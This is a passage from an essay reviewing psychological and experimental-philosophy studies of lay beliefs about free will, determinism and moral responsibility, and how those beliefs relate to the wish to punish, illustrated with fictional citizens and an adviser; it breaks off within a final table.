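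Older scales had obvious faults. The instructions for a 1982 scale defined free will and determinism as opposites and asked people to place themselves between the two, so Omar could not have expressed his view on it. A later and very common scale, the FAD-Plus, avoids this mistake, but three of its seven free will statements are about responsibility or blame, such as "Criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do". A person could therefore get a high free will score just by being strict about criminals. Stinnett, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing free will from moral responsibility when measuring free will beliefs*, used data from 1,700 participants to divide those seven statements into two measures.

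The Free Will Inventory has a different weakness, which is that a convinced compatibilist may get a lower free will score than someone who has never thought about the matter. So many people agreed with some of the early statements that Nadelhoffer and colleagues added words such as "always" and "completely" to spread the answers out. One of the final statements is that people have free will even when external circumstances completely limit their choices. Omar should reject that statement, which would lower his score, because he thinks threats can take away the freedom that desert requires.

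The scores also don't show whether a person thinks that free will and determinism are compatible. A compatibilist may not score high on both, because compatibilism doesn't require accepting determinism, and Omar may well doubt it. Someone who believes in free will and rejects determinism could hold either Ruth's view or Omar's.

Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019), in *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, gave both parts of the inventory to 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. Similar shares of Americans and Singaporeans believed in free will (82% and 85%), but fewer Americans believed in determinism (31%, against 59% of Singaporeans). In both countries, people who believed more strongly in free will also tended to believe more strongly in determinism, though the link was weak in the American sample. One would expect the opposite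 if most people were libertarians who applied their view consistently.

Three statements in the second part look as if they should separate Ruth from Omar:

- Free will is the ability to choose differently even if the past, the situation and the person's own desires and beliefs were exactly the same. In the United States 77% agreed, and in Singapore 83%.
- Free will is the ability to choose on the basis of one's beliefs and desires, so that different beliefs or desires would have led to a different choice. Here 57% and 64% agreed.
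- People have free will as long as nobody coerces or constrains them. About a quarter of the Americans agreed, and about half of the Singaporeans.

Among people who accepted a compatibilist definition, 86% in the United States and 92% in Singapore also accepted an incompatibilist one. Wisniewski and colleagues call this paradoxical, but some of these people may have been consistent. Ruth accepts most of what Omar requires and also requires that the decision be open. She can agree with the first two statements if she reads each as naming a part of free will, but she can't consistently agree with the third, because it makes freedom from coercion enough for free will. The third statement is therefore the most likely to distinguish her view from Omar's.

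### Stories about determined worlds

Researchers can use a story to ask people about the case that divides compatibilists from incompatibilists. In 2005 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a future supercomputer that can predict events from all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a particular bank at a particular minute, and he does. Figdor and Phelan (2015) report in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?* that 76% of those asked said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and that 83% of another group said he was morally blameworthy.

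*Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, lists the sample as only 21 people. But when Murray and colleagues gave the same story to 73 people, 70% agreed that people in it could act of their own free will and 86% that they could be morally responsible, so the original figures were not due to chance. Nahmias and colleagues got a similar result in 2006 with a story about a universe that keeps restarting from the same conditions, where Jill steals the same necklace every time. Of 86 people, 66% said she did so of her own free will, although Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, note that the figure was considerably lower when others repeated the study.

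Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different answer in 2007. They described two universes to 41 people. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Nearly everyone thought that our universe was more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked some participants whether it was possible in Universe A "for a person to be fully morally responsible for their actions", and 86% said no. They told the others about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

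People gave the incompatibilist answer to a general question and the compatibilist answer about a particular murderer. Nichols and Knobe suggest that most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that a horrible crime provokes an emotional reaction that overrides it. To support this, they report that participants were almost three times as likely to hold a man in Universe A responsible for stalking and raping a stranger as for cheating on his taxes. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that the rape story is also more concrete than the tax story, since there are many ways to cheat on one's taxes and the students who took part had probably never filed a complicated return. He thinks people use different mental systems to judge concrete episodes and general principles, so neither answer would reflect their real view better than the other.

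Dana's embezzlement is much more like tax fraud than like burning a family to death. So on either explanation, even if Omar gave the compatibilist answer about Bill, the adviser still does not know what he would say about a bookkeeper.

People may also agree less on the general question than the original study's 86% suggests. When Murray and colleagues described the two universes to 75 people, 51% agreed that people in Universe A could be morally responsible, compared with 14% in the original study. They had left out the word "fully" and used a seven-point scale, and they do not present the result as a failed replication. But if dropping "fully" can change so many answers, the 86% is a poor guide to what people think about ordinary, partial blame.

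People's answers also depend on whether the story is about our universe or another one. Figdor and Phelan describe a study in which Adina Roskies and Nichols told one group that eminent scientists in another universe had become convinced of determinism, and told a second group the same about scientists in ours. People tended to agree that full responsibility was impossible in the other universe, but were much less willing to say so about their own. Ruth might sincerely deny that anyone in Universe A deserves blame, yet keep blaming Dana if physicists announced that our universe was like Universe A.

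### Differences between countries

The early studies used American participants. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) put Nichols and Knobe's general question to 231 students in four places. Most students in each group said that full moral responsibility was impossible in Universe A: 75% in the United States, 72% in India, 63% in Hong Kong and 68% in Colombia. Most in each group also thought that our universe was not deterministic, from 65% in Hong Kong to 85% in India. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with only 40 students from Hong Kong, the study could have detected only large ones. All the participants were at universities, so they had probably met Western ideas about freedom.

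By contrast, 61% of the minority who thought that our universe was like A said that people in A could be fully responsible. They may already have been compatibilists, or people who accept determinism may adjust their idea of responsibility to fit it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each student answered only once.

A much larger study, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2019), found clearer differences. It surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Each person read one of two murder stories. In the first, Bill kills his family in a universe where "everything that happens is completely brought about by whatever happened before it". The second adapts Harry Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. Scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain so that they can make him kill his friend Adam if he decides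 not to, but he decides to kill Adam and they never use it. Neither man could have avoided the killing, but Martin is the source of his decision in a way that Bill, on an incompatibilist view, is not.

| Judgment | Bill, in a determined universe | Martin, with the unused chip |
|---|---|---|
| He acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Control (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Blame (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Punishment deserved (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |

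Martin's results support Frankfurt, since most people do not think someone needs an alternative to act freely or deserve blame. Bill's are harder to classify, because slightly more than half of the participants denied that he acted freely, but the average punishment was still well above the midpoint of 4. Even if everyone who called Bill free had chosen the maximum punishment, the others would still have averaged about 3.3 on a scale where 1 meant no punishment. So some people who thought he did not act freely also thought he deserved to be punished. Figdor and Phelan concluded from their own experiments that ordinary people do not treat free will as necessary for moral responsibility. An adviser who asked Ruth only about free will could therefore misjudge what she thinks people deserve.

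In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people generally judged Martin freer and more deserving of blame and punishment than Bill. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they assigned the two men about the same blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with evidence that people in Asia more often explain behaviour by a person's situation than by his character. That is plausible, but they did not measure how their participants explained behaviour, and the stories differ in length and motive as well as in the source of the decision. The result does not contradict the four-country study, which asked an abstract question that did not involve a murderer.

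Hannikainen and colleagues also gave people three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those who solved more of them were slightly less likely to say that Bill acted freely (a correlation of −0.16), including in Asia. This suggests that some people move towards the incompatibilist answer when they think harder, though most professional philosophers, who presumably think about it even harder, lean towards compatibilism.

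### Whether people understand the stories

Hannikainen and colleagues left out many participants before calculating those averages. Of the people who read about Bill, 31% contradicted the story by saying afterwards that earlier events had not brought about the murder and that it did not have to happen.

Other researchers have looked for the reverse mistake, in which people take determinism to be more threatening than it is. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, tried to explain the conflict between the early results this way. (This is Dylan Murray, not the Samuel Murray who wrote the study of the supercomputer and the two universes mentioned above with Elise Dykhuis and Thomas Nadelhoffer.) Murray and Nahmias found that many people who read about a determined world think a person's beliefs and desires would make no difference to what she did there. Philosophers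 call this bypassing, because the causes of the act seem to go around the person's mind. If Dana's wishes had been bypassed, she would have taken the money even if she had not wanted it. Determinism does not imply this any more than it implies fatalism, since her wishes may be among the causes of the theft.

If bypassing explains why people say that nobody in Universe A is responsible, those people are not really incompatibilists, since Omar would also excuse someone whose wishes had no effect on her actions. But a correlation between the two answers does not show which produced the other. Someone might first feel that a person whose actions are determined isn't responsible, and then choose the answer about beliefs and desires that fits that feeling.

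Samuel Murray and colleagues tested for three kinds of error at once. They recruited 556 people who had passed the usual checks on attention and comprehension, gave each of them one of seven descriptions of determinism from earlier studies, and asked how far they agreed with six statements. With the names changed to suit the story, these were the statements:

- For bypassing, that it makes no sense to say that Jeremy made his own choice, and that "It's not up to Jeremy whether or not to rob the bank".
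- For fatalism, that Jeremy would have robbed the bank whatever he tried to do, and that he "will rob the bank no matter what".
- For what they call intrusion, meaning that the reader brings chance into a story that excludes it, that Jeremy might have chosen otherwise even if everything before his decision, including the laws of nature, had been the same, and that it was open to him not to rob the bank at the moment he decided to.

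On average, 69% of participants leaned towards agreeing with the bypassing pair, 82% with the fatalism pair and 55% with the intrusion pair. About a third made all three errors, and fewer than 3% made none.

People's ratings of free will varied with which of these errors they made. Among people who did not bring in chance, those who accepted bypassing rated free will at 2.7 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those who did not accept it. People who did bring in chance gave ratings of about 5.3 whether or not they accepted bypassing. The bypassing error may help explain why the supercomputer and Universe A produced such different results in the early studies. In the new data, 58% of people who read about the supercomputer made this error, compared with 85% of those who read about the two universes.

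However, some of the "errors" are disputable. Incompatibilists argue that if determinism is true, a theft is not up to the thief. Ruth could agree with that statement because she understood determinism and had thought about what follows from it. Murray and colleagues reply that in earlier work, participants' answers to the bypassing statements closely matched their answers to a statement that what Jeremy wants and believes has no effect on what he does. That makes their reading more likely for most participants, but not for Ruth in particular. Similarly, some compatibilists think that another choice can be open to a person in the relevant sense even if determinism is true. The clearest mistake is to say that Jeremy might have chosen otherwise given the same past and laws, since determinism rules that out.

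The inconsistencies are harder to dismiss. Of the 556 people, 36% accepted both bypassing and intrusion. Roughly, they thought that the robbery was not up to Jeremy but that he could have chosen not to commit it. Murray and colleagues conclude that most people cannot draw the central inferences about determinism, and that their answers to these stories therefore do not show whether they think determinism is compatible with free will. They call this the tracking problem. Better stories might help, but errors were common with all seven descriptions, and it is not obvious how to explain determinism more clearly without technical language.

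### Conflicting intuitions or no concept

Inconsistent answers could come from people who hold two incompatible views or from people who hold no view. Knobe and Samuel Murray debated this on a philosophy blog in May 2025.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that researchers should take the strange answers at face value. If a survey on abortion found people who thought that it sends the fetus's soul to hell, a researcher might consider them badly mistaken, but it would be wrong to rewrite the questions until nobody gave that answer. Similarly, people who say that beliefs and values would have no effect in a determined world may really think so. Knobe points out that they do not make this mistake about computers, whose output they say would depend on data and code. They also think that a person in a determined world could have a craving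 for ice cream and give in to it, but could not resist it. He takes this to mean that most people hold a very extreme form of incompatibilism, on which determinism would rule out ordinary self-control as well as moral responsibility.

Murray answered in the comments that his participants' views were more inconsistent than extreme. A fair number agreed that a person will do the act no matter what, that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice, and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise. Murray suggested that people who have not studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, just as they might have no concept of nuclear fission. Knobe agreed that people have conflicting intuitions. He thinks they are drawn to both compatibilism and incompatibilism, as philosophers are, but are not bothered enough to spend decades trying to resolve the conflict. Murray then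 accepted that inconsistency alone does not prove that people lack the concept, and neither claimed to know what evidence would settle the question.

The computer result favours Knobe somewhat. If people could not follow a description of determinism, they should be just as confused about machines. But Murray could say that anyone who has used a computer knows that its output depends on its program, without needing the concept of determinism. A better test would be to teach people what determinism does and does not imply and ask them again some weeks later. Many of them should still feel pulled both ways if Knobe is right, whereas their first answers should predict little about their later ones if Murray is right.

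The adviser would treat Ruth differently depending on who is right. If she has two conflicting intuitions, both are part of what she believes, and the adviser should not discard one because the other came up in a survey. If she has no concept of determinism, neither answer shows what her desert condition is, and the adviser has to explain the idea before asking for her view.

### Souls and the absence of constraint

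Another way to avoid influencing people's answers is to ask them to say in their own words what free will is. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) systematically reviews 36 psychological studies on the subject, with 10,176 participants. In one of these, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked 180 American undergraduates to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. About 65% mentioned making a choice, 33% following one's desires, and 29% being free from internal or external constraints. In a later study, Monroe and Malle asked 39 people what a living thing or a robot would need in order to have free will. The most common answer was the ability to choose, at 81%, and 28% mentioned a soul.

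Lam and Yeung conclude that ordinary people think of free will as the ability to choose in line with one's goals, without coercion and reasonably free of other constraints. That is close to Omar's condition. They find the evidence on souls and determinism inconclusive.

The figures on souls seem to conflict. Only 28% of Monroe and Malle's participants mentioned a soul unprompted, but in the survey by Wisniewski and colleagues, 77% of the Americans and 83% of the Singaporeans agreed that if people turned out to have no immaterial souls, they would have no free will. Belief in dualism also predicted belief in free will better than belief in determinism did. Part of the explanation is probably that agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of it. People may also think a soul is what makes conscious decisions possible. In experiments by Andrew Vonasch and colleagues, which Lam and Yeung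 summarise, people attributed less free will to someone without a soul, but almost entirely because they thought such a person would be less able to make conscious decisions. Someone may therefore say that free will requires a soul even if she only cares about the ability to make conscious decisions, whatever makes it possible.

If Ruth thinks of souls in this way, she can keep her claim about Dana even if she learns that brains can make decisions without a soul. But if she thinks that Dana's decision had to escape the laws of physics, and that only a soul can escape them, then a soul is part of her desert condition and is another latent variable.

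People also distinguish between predicting a decision and controlling it. In a study of 44 undergraduates that Lam and Yeung include, 86% of participants attributed free will to someone whose choice neuroscientists had predicted, but only 23% did so when the neuroscientists had manipulated it. This result is somewhat encouraging for compatibilists who look for a difference between Derk Pereboom's manipulated Plum and an ordinary determined person. But a choice can be predictable without being determined, so the participants may have believed that the person could have chosen otherwise.

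Lam and Yeung's review excluded experimental philosophy, even though that field produced most of the studies designed to test whether people think free will and determinism are compatible. One person did the screening, and most of the samples came from the United States. People may also leave out things they take for granted when they define free will. Someone might never mention that the future has to be open, because it has not occurred to her that it might not be. Murray and colleagues add that if people have no concept of determinism, we should expect their definitions not to mention it.

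### What to ask Ruth and Omar

Suppose Omar answers a single survey question by saying that Jeremy, the bank robber in the supercomputer story, is blameworthy. The adviser may take this as some evidence that Omar is a compatibilist. But Omar would also say this if he had wrongly assumed that the story left room for chance, if he disliked bank robbers too much to think about the computer, or if by "blameworthy" he meant that blaming robbers discourages robbery. Now suppose Ruth says that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible. She may be an incompatibilist, or she may think that people's wishes would have no effect there, or she may object only to the word "fully". The adviser can't tell from either answer what Omar or Ruth would want done with Dana. The adviser should be even more cautious about guessing a citizen's view from the majority view in her country, because no group in these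 studies was close to unanimous.

A few more questions would rule out most of these alternatives. The adviser could describe a world in which events before Dana's birth, together with the laws of nature, made it certain that she would steal. It should add that these events worked through her own wishes and reasoning, and that nobody threatened or manipulated her. The table gives the answers each citizen's view implies.

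| Question | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same past and the same laws, might she have decided not to steal? | No | No | No |
| Would she have stolen the money whatever she wanted or believed? | No | No | No |
| Does she deserve to fare even slightly worse for stealing, if that would benefit nobody? | No | Yes | No |
| Would she deserve it if her decision had been open until she made it? | Yes | Yes | No |

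The first two questions check understanding. If Ruth answers yes to the first, she is still imagining a world with chance in it, and if she answers yes to the second, she is imagining one in which Dana's mind is bypassed. In either case, the adviser should explain the case again before relying on anything else she says. The third question distinguishes Ruth's view from Omar's. It is about desert instead of free will, and it specifies that nobody would benefit so that her answer is about basic desert. The fourth distinguishes her view from Ines's, which the adviser could not otherwise tell apart from hers. The story includes events before Dana's birth because Ruth might accept Robert Kane's view that a person can deserve blame for an inevitable act if it resulted from their earlier free choices.

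The adviser should also ask the third question about people in general, without mentioning Dana, because the wording of a case can change the answer. If Ruth says nobody in such a world deserves punishment but Dana does, the adviser can show her the two answers and ask which she would rather give up. She may choose one at once, or realize after some thought that she had misread the story. If she still feels pulled both ways, the adviser should record how confident she is in each answer instead of giving her a single label.

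## Testing whether the wish to punish depends on belief in free will

Ruth says that Dana deserves prison only if Dana's decision to steal was open until she made it. Ruth may be describing her values correctly, or she may want Dana punished in any case and believe in open decisions partly because they would justify the punishment. She could give the same answers to a questionnaire either way.

A person's wish to punish depends on their belief in free will only if losing the belief would weaken the wish. The influence could also run the other way, with the wish coming first and helping to produce the belief. Psychologists have compared people with stronger and weaker beliefs in free will, and have also tried to change what people believe or how much they want to punish.

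### Correlations

Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, surveyed 8,917 people. They measured belief in free will with the five free will statements from the Free Will Inventory. Participants also read ten short confessions of minor wrongs and rated how much each person deserved punishment, from 1 to 7. In one confession, a person renting a car keeps the extra change an attendant handed over by mistake. In another, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note.

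People who believed more strongly in free will gave higher ratings of deserved punishment. Within countries, each additional standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average) of belief went with a rating 0.11 points higher, after allowing for age, gender, religion and politics. This difference is small, as someone two standard deviations above the average in belief would give a rating less than half a point higher than someone two standard deviations below it. The importance of religion in a person's life had a larger coefficient, 0.18.

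The coefficient between countries was 0.24, so countries with a higher average belief in free will tended to be more punitive. However, Walton and colleagues found that average scores may not be comparable across countries. Two people who believe in free will equally strongly might score differently because they live in different countries or read different translations. This problem doesn't affect the coefficient within countries.

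Walton and colleagues also compared each country's average belief in free will with its acceptance of the death penalty in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and found no significant relation. The comparison covered only 38 countries according to their table, though their text gives 44. Acceptance was an estimated 0.65 points higher on a ten-point scale for each point of belief, with a standard error of 0.74, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relation to a large positive one. An earlier international study by Martin and colleagues found that individuals who believed in free will were more likely to support the death penalty, but it measured the belief with only two questions.

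In *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (2026), 98 Norwegians, 115 Swedes and 115 Britons stated their beliefs and chose a punishment for a fictional crime. The British participants believed more strongly in libertarian free will and dualism, and the Norwegians and Swedes chose milder punishments. Across the whole sample, people with a stronger belief in free will preferred harsher sentences. But the national differences alone could produce such a correlation. Norwegian and Swedish justice emphasises rehabilitation, so people who grow up there may learn to favour mild sentences for reasons unrelated to free will.

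Neither survey separates basic desert from other reasons to punish. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, tried to do this with 244 Americans. They described retribution and the social benefits of punishment, and asked how important each should be. People who scored one standard deviation higher on belief in free will were 0.24 standard deviations higher in support for retribution, or 0.16 after adjusting for politics, religion and other characteristics. The belief had almost no association with support for punishing for its social benefits. This is what one would expect if belief in free will supports desert claims in particular. But they measured the belief with the FAD-Plus, on which people can score high just by being strict about criminals, so the questionnaire itself may have produced some of the correlation.

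These scales don't distinguish Ruth from Omar, so a correlation could come entirely from the difference between people like Ines and everyone else. A correlation would not show whether Ruth would change her mind about Dana if she stopped believing in open decisions.

### Experiments that try to weaken the belief

In their best-known experiment, Shariff and colleagues gave 46 students one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One rejected free will and described human behaviour as the product of mechanisms; the other was on an unrelated subject. The students then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, a two-year treatment would almost certainly stop him from offending again, and both lawyers agreed that holding him any longer would not deter anyone else. The students chose how long he should spend in prison after the treatment. Since the extra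 years would serve neither to reform him nor to deter others, this comes close to a test of basic desert.

The students chose from seven options, ranging from no prison to life in prison, where option 3 was five years and option 4 was ten. Those who had read the passage against free will averaged 2.9, or about five years, and the others averaged 4.0, or about ten. So even the first group wanted to imprison the man for about five years, though this would bring no benefit. Either the passage had not convinced them, or much of their wish to punish did not depend on believing in free will.

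In a second experiment, 88 students read popular science articles on either brain research or unrelated topics such as headache remedies. The brain articles reported that people's movements do not always match their conscious intentions, but did not mention free will. Students who read them blamed the same killer less and chose shorter sentences, with an average of 3.1 compared with 3.8 among the other students.

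Shariff and colleagues also followed students through ten weeks of a neuroscience course. Their average recommendation fell from 3.4 to 2.9, while that of geography students fell from 3.3 to 3.1. Only the neuroscience students' drop was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' drops could easily have arisen by chance, so the course may have had no effect. The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain became more lenient, but grades in the course did not predict any change.

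In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) failed to find the effect in larger samples. In their first study, 1,080 people rewrote 15 statements in their own words. Half got statements claiming, for example, that brain activity determines all behaviour, and half got neutral facts. Agreement with "I have free will" averaged 67 out of 100 in the first group and 83 in the second. Some participants then judged a person who had stolen 80 cents from a stranger, and others could punish that person by taking away some of the money. The first and second groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed or punished the thief.

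Monroe and colleagues tried six challenges to free will on 275 people at a beach in Rhode Island, including the Crick passage and a supercomputer that predicts behaviour. None changed how much people blamed someone for a bad act. Across all the groups, 78% said it was "certainly correct" that the wrongdoer had free will. People can apparently accept an argument about humans in general without applying it to the person they are judging.

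A third study, of 191 students, compared the effect of general belief in free will with the effect of the wrongdoer's ability to choose. The students watched a video in which a woman took ten dollars from her partner in an experiment. In one version she chose to take it, and in the other the roll of a die determined whether she did. People blamed and punished her much more if she had chosen, but reading statements against free will again made no significant difference. Monroe and colleagues conclude that moral judgments depend on a person's capacity to choose, not on general beliefs about free will. But Ruth, Omar and Ines would all expect people to blame the woman less if she didn't decide to steal, so the comparison doesn't test the extra condition that only Ruth imposes.

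In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, a 2022 meta-analysis, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, arguments against free will lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, it fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07, so the effect could be zero. Small experiments tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. Statistical corrections for this bias reduced the estimate to zero, but they are unreliable with so few experiments. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues also cite a study in which professional judges believed less in free will after reading a text against it,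 but did not change their judgments.

These results do not prove that the wish to punish is independent of belief in free will, because the changes in belief were small. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.24 that Shariff and colleagues found came from the effect of belief on support for retribution. An argument that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations should then lower that support by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The weaker correlation that Walton and colleagues found implies an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations.

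The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the original result. In a separate sample, the Crick passage lowered belief by about 0.35 standard deviations, but the sentences recommended by the two groups of students, 46 in all, differed by 0.82 standard deviations. If belief alone caused this difference, a change of one standard deviation in belief would have to change the sentence by more than two standard deviations, about ten times as much as the correlation suggests. Imprecise questionnaires can make a relation look weaker than it is, but hardly by that much. More likely, chance exaggerated the result, or the passage affected the students in some other way.

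It is also uncertain whether reading a text changes anyone's belief. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will over time?*, tested this in a registered report, whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data. In the first two experiments, people who had read a text against free will still reported a weaker belief the next day, and in the second experiment also a week later. In the third, the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the text, and the lasting effect disappeared. Participants in the first two experiments may therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The third experiment doesn't rule out a brief change immediately after reading, but a person who briefly reports doubting free will in a laboratory is a poor model of Ruth after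 she has given up her belief.

### Evidence about a particular offender

People do respond to evidence about the person they are judging. Walton and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce in which participants who learned about an office bully's difficult past thought he had less control over how he became the person he was, and became less punitive. This idea of control resembles Kane's requirement that a person have helped to form her own character. But a sad story also arouses sympathy, which might make people less punitive without changing their beliefs about free will.

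Blakey (2017), in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?*, questioned 728 people at a London theatre. The play explained that the parts of the brain that make risks rewarding develop earlier than those that support self-control. Some judged an offender before the play and others afterwards. Those who had seen it thought a young offender less morally responsible, especially for a first offence, but the two groups' judgments of an adult offender did not differ.

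If the audience had concluded that nobody is responsible for what their brain causes, they should have excused the adult as well. They seem to have concluded only that teenagers have less self-control, an excuse Omar accepts as readily as Ruth does. To learn whether Ruth's wish to punish depends on openness in particular, the adviser needs a case in which the offender has normal self-control and the only thing that changes is whether earlier events settled the offender's decision.

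### Whether the wish to punish comes first

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. In five studies, they reported that people believed more strongly in free will after thinking about an immoral act than after thinking about a neutral one, and that a stronger wish to punish explained the difference. People also expressed more belief in free will when they thought someone nearby had cheated. Belief was also stronger in countries with more crime, though comparing countries cannot show that crime caused the stronger belief.

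If this is right, the correlations are real, but they arise because the wish to punish strengthens belief in free will. Dana's theft makes Ruth angry, her anger makes her want to punish Dana, and she then becomes more confident that people choose freely. An argument against free will would do little to reduce her anger, and this would also explain why most of the experiments with texts failed.

Monroe and Ysidron (2019) repeated some of these experiments. They confirmed that people attribute more free will to someone who acts immorally than to someone who does something neutral, but they did not confirm that thinking about immoral acts strengthens belief in human free will as a whole. They proposed another explanation, that people attribute free will to anyone who departs from a norm, whether the act is good, bad or merely strange. When someone does what everybody does, the situation seems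 to explain it, whereas an unusual act seems to come from the person. On this account, observers would see free will in Eli's decision to expose a colleague against his own interests, although nobody wants to punish him.

Clark, Bo Winegard and Azim Shariff replied in *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021). They reported 14 new studies, seven of them preregistered (with plans recorded in advance), with 4,014 participants. The results supported the original theory both for judgments of individual wrongdoers and for belief in human free will as a whole. The effects appeared again in eight studies designed to test the rival explanation. The researchers called the evidence supportive but "not dispositive".

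Both sides agree that people see more free will in an immoral act than in a neutral one. The adviser should therefore expect Ruth to be surer that Dana chose freely than that her colleagues did when they came to work that morning, even though she has no better evidence about what went on in Dana's brain. The claim about her general belief in free will is less secure. Even if reading about a crime temporarily strengthens that belief, this doesn't show that the wish to punish created it. Ruth may have believed since childhood that her decisions are open, mainly because they feel open to her.

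Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, extended the theory to compatibilism, suggesting that people call free will compatible with determinism when they need to do so to keep holding others responsible. In one study, 106 students read that humans have free will and can deserve praise and blame. Half then read an argument that our universe is deterministic, and the other half read an argument that it is not. All were asked whether people could have free will and be morally responsible if prior causes made all behaviour inevitable. Of those who read the argument for determinism, 44% said yes, compared with 21% of the others. Logically, the answer should not depend on whether our universe is deterministic. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister infer that determinism threatened the students' belief in responsibility, and that the students became more compatibilist to protect it.

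A simpler possible explanation is that the first group said yes because they understood determinism better. The argument for determinism explained that past events affect decisions by affecting thoughts and desires, which makes readers less likely to make the bypassing error of thinking that a person's wishes make no difference. But only 41% of the group correctly answered that, according to the argument, the same events would always lead to the same decision.

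In a second study, 370 students read a description of either libertarian or compatibilist free will and judged whether it was enough for moral responsibility. Some judged people in general, some a man who murdered his wife, and some a man who gave 90% of his salary to a children's cancer centre. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister predicted that having a particular person to praise or blame would make students more willing to accept the compatibilist description as sufficient, but would hardly affect their judgments of the libertarian one, which most people already accept. Having a particular person to judge made about the same difference with both descriptions. People may want to praise or blame a particular person whatever the theory, but this study doesn't show that this wish makes them compatibilists.

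In a later experiment in the series, which is harder to explain away, some participants read that moral responsibility could survive even without free will, and their compatibilist beliefs became weaker. People seem to have held those beliefs partly to protect responsibility, and to have needed them less once they had another way to protect it. The adviser could similarly tell Ruth that Ines's approach would still allow the firm to recover its money and keep Dana away from its accounts. Ruth might then become less certain that Dana's decision was open.

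### If our own universe were deterministic

In a 2008 study mentioned earlier, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols found that people were far more willing to accept free choice and moral responsibility in a deterministic universe if that universe was their own. This is the study that most directly challenges Ruth's condition. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister quote Roskies and Nichols's conclusion that "the intuition that we are in fact morally responsible is a non-negotiable intuition".

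If Ruth thought responsibility required open decisions in every universe, she would give the same answer about both. People who give different answers seem surer that human beings are responsible than they are of any theory about what responsibility requires. They can accept an incompatibilist theory for strangers in another universe, but in their own it would excuse everyone who has ever wronged them, and many people would rather give up the theory. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister take the result as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to hold people responsible comes first.

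On a second reading, people's answers may be consistent. Before chemists analysed water, people used the word for whatever the stuff in their rivers turned out to be. If that stuff is H2O, then a liquid in another universe that looks similar but has a different chemical make-up is not water. Perhaps people use "free choice" in the same way, for whatever happens when a normal adult makes a decision. If our decisions turn out to be undetermined, then beings whose decisions are determined lack free choice, but if ours turn out to be determined, then free choice never required undetermined decisions. Someone who used the term this way could consistently say that responsibility is impossible in a deterministic universe elsewhere but possible in our own universe even if it is deterministic.

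On this second reading, Ruth's desert condition is that Dana decided the way people normally do. Ruth describes the condition as openness only because she assumes that normal decisions are open. If she learned that determinism is true, she would have to correct her description, but the condition could still be met. This reading also fits the four-country survey described earlier, in which most of the minority who thought our universe was deterministic said that people in such a universe could be fully responsible.

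The study is a limited guide to Ruth's case. Each person answered about only one universe, so no individual contradicted herself, and people who noticed the difference in the answers might have wanted to correct it. The study also asked people to suppose that determinism was true without convincing them that it was. Ruth might predict that she would go on blaming Dana, but find that her resentment faded over the years if she really came to think that the theft had been inevitable since before Dana was born. Or she might predict that she would forgive Dana and find that she could not.

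### How to tell which pattern fits Ruth

The table shows what the adviser could expect to see if Ruth's wish to punish Dana for its own sake depends on her belief in open decisions, is independent of it, or comes before it.

| Ruth's wish to punish | If she comes to doubt that Dana's decision was open | If the theft turns out to be crueller than she thought | If she has to accept that our universe is deterministic |
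|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | She wants less punishment | She wants more punishment, but is no surer that the decision was open | She stops wanting Dana to suffer for what she did |
| Independent | She wants the same punishment | She wants more punishment, but is no surer that the decision was open | She wants the same punishment and drops the belief in open decisions |
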